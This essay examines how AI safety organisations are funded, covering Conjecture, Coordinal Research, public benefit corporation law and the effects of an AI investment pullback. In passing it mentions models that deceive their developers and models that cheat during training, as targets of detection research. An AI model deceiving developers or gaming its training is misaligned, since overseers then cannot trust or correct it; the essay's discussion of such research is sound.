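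A commenter with no stake in the company defended its approach. He argued that this kind of research looks for a few large successes, so most early results should be expected to be unimpressive. He also said the critics had not asked the investors what they wanted. Another commenter replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success, and that it is sensible to assume venture investors want a profit until someone shows otherwise. The first commenter then conceded that the critics were entitled to advise people against working there. The critics thought $10 million and twenty staff was a lot to devote to speculation.

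Both sides look partly right in hindsight. The early programme, which the critics judged most harshly, produced the work on sparse autoencoders, arguably the kind of success the defender had in mind. But the critics were right about the hiring, because a smaller company could have kept its interpretability team for longer on the same money.

Running short of money may not be the main reason Conjecture ended. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a British company record from early 2026, lists the company's latest accounts as those of a small company exempt from audit, which is consistent with modest sales but doesn't prove them. Leahy had also become more interested in politics than in products. In essays on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, he disagreed with people who propose simply building a "safe" superintelligence, which is Safe Superintelligence's whole plan. He left to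 become US director of ControlAI, a campaign group whose *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing such systems.

### A smaller company that stopped during the boom

Coordinal Research was building software to automate safety experiments. A researcher would describe a study to repeat, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of what it had done. In 2025 the company raised $125,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). It spent more than half on computing and contractors. The founder estimated that the rest would have covered two San Francisco salaries for six months at most.

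At a startup accelerator, Coordinal's founder concluded that "most fundable for-profit safety work is security middleware", software that sits between a business and the AI it uses. Zenity sells a similar product. Coordinal kept working on automating research and spent about $30,000 in a month improving its system on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Excluding outliers, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Newer models from AI developers soon matched that result, and parts of Coordinal's software had become standard features of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

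Coordinal then asked Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for $1 million to fund a year's work on automated replication. The grantmaker declined in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience. By then the founder was exhausted and had decided to stop, though the company still formally exists.

The founder also blamed personal mistakes, such as building too much before showing it to anyone, and parted with two co-founders in four months, so better funding might not have saved the company. But it ran out of options while investors were putting record sums into AI, so this kind of failure can happen without a contraction. The founder's most useful observation is that a small grant can do harm by keeping people trying without giving them enough money to do the work.

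### What a public benefit charter protects

Apollo Research, Goodfire, &Truth and Anthropic are all public benefit corporations. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. They can fund research that has no buyer, or refuse a profitable contract, with little risk that a shareholder will win a lawsuit over it.

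Directors of ordinary companies also have considerable freedom, so being a public benefit corporation matters most in a sale. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware company decides to sell for cash, it generally has to seek the best price. A public benefit corporation's board can accept $200 million from a buyer that will keep the research team and reject $250 million from one that won't.

The charter doesn't oblige anyone to invest, however. Only shareholders, not staff, customers or the public, can sue to enforce the purpose, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove the company's public benefit status. Venture investors usually have contracts that let them block a sale or a new issue of shares, and those who rescue a company in a down round can ask for more control.

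Cash in the bank protects a company's safety research better than its charter does. Suppose a public benefit corporation has $3 million and loses $500,000 a month, and an investor offers it $20 million if it closes its research team. The directors may lawfully refuse, but they then have six months to find another investor. With $12 million they would have two years, and could probably bargain.

Conjecture's founders had stronger legal protection than this because they controlled the votes, but the company still changed its work after a failed funding round. The critics suggested transferring its voting shares to an outside board after a trigger, such as total investment passing a set level. That might have stopped founders or investors from putting profit first at a critical moment, but an outside board couldn't have paid the researchers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same limit,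 and it was already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

### Should safety research be a business at all?

Supporters of for-profit safety companies argue that they can grow larger and, as BlueDot also argues, that customers impose discipline. Conjecture wanted to expand alignment research faster than grants would allow. Donors can also be unreliable. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged machine-learning professionals to work on safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. In *Arkose is Closing*, the group reported that 78% said their first call had sped up their involvement. It closed because it had applied to every major funder in its area and received little or no feedback.

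A company can approach both donors and investors, as Conjecture and Coordinal did, but it may not raise enough from either. Coordinal's founder thinks both sources distort research, because donors prefer ideas the field already accepts and people with research credentials, while investors prefer products.

Critics reply that the most important research has no buyer, and that better marketing wouldn't fix this, because much of the harm that safety researchers worry about would fall on people other than a safety company's customers. If a study showed developers how to detect a model that deceives them, it might prevent $1 billion of expected harm across the world. A developer that would bear 1% of that harm would gain $10 million from the study. It would have no selfish reason to pay more than that, and it might pay nothing if it expected a rival or a charity to fund the work and publish the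 answer.

Conjecture planned to fund its safety research with the profit from a commercial product. That can work if the product is very profitable, as Anthropic's is, but Conjecture's product, Verbalize, had to compete with free software.

Critics also worry that safety companies speed up the AI development they want to make safe. EleutherAI's free models helped safety researchers who could not otherwise have studied a large model. But CoreWeave, which supplied the computing, also used the models to sell its own service, and the critics of Conjecture thought EleutherAI had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Goodfire's detectors could likewise help both safety and AI development, since a model that cheats less in training is safer and more useful.

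Coordinal bet that AI would automate research anyway, so safety researchers should have the tools early. Suppose there are 500 safety researchers and 10,000 other AI researchers, or one safety researcher for every 20 others. A tool that makes safety researchers 50% faster and everyone else 10% faster would make them as productive as 750 and 11,000 people, or about one for every 15. Safety research gets a larger share of the total, although powerful AI arrives sooner. If the tool speeds everyone up equally, the ratio stays at one to 20 and there is less time for safety research before powerful AI arrives. Coordinal's experience with Claude Code suggests that general tools spread quickly to everyone, which supports the critics. A tool for detecting deception would probably help safety researchers more than others, so the objection to it is weaker.

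It also matters how much a small company adds to the race. Even the critics thought Conjecture added far less to it than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

### Could a contraction help safety research?

A pullback in AI investment would lower some costs. A nonprofit with a budget of $5 million might spend $1 million on computing and employ ten researchers at $400,000 each. If computing fell to $600,000 and researchers to $300,000 each, the same budget would pay for 14. But if its donors held AI shares and gave 30% less as a result, it could afford only nine. Lower costs would help organisations that already have cash, or whose donors made their money outside AI.

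The larger possible benefit is time. If AI developers had less to spend on training, the most powerful systems might arrive later, and safety researchers would have longer to prepare. Against that, developers employ many safety researchers themselves and could dismiss some of them. If safety research shrinks by a fraction c, and the systems that worry people would otherwise have arrived in T years, the total amount of research done beforehand stays the same only if the contraction delays them by at least

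delay = T × c / (1 − c)

With T at four years, the required delay grows quickly:

| Cut in safety research | Delay needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months |
| 20% | 12 months |
| 40% | 32 months |

The formula counts all researchers equally, but those working at AI developers can study unreleased models, so outsiders could not fully replace them. Some safety work, such as writing laws or learning from accidents, also depends on time and would benefit from a delay even if fewer people worked on it.

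Past cuts suggest that developers can reduce safety work even without a funding crisis. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. While cutting 10,000 jobs in early 2023, Microsoft closed a small team that helped product designers apply its AI ethics principles, though it kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Neither case proves that a contraction would lead to deep cuts, and the public alarm after the security incidents of 2026 would make such cuts more embarrassing now.

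A bigger problem for the hopeful view is that safety research could shrink some time before development slows. A developer with take-or-pay computing contracts, like some of Anthropic's, must pay for the computing whether or not it uses it. It therefore has good reason to keep training models and to look for savings in budgets it can cut within weeks, which may include safety research.
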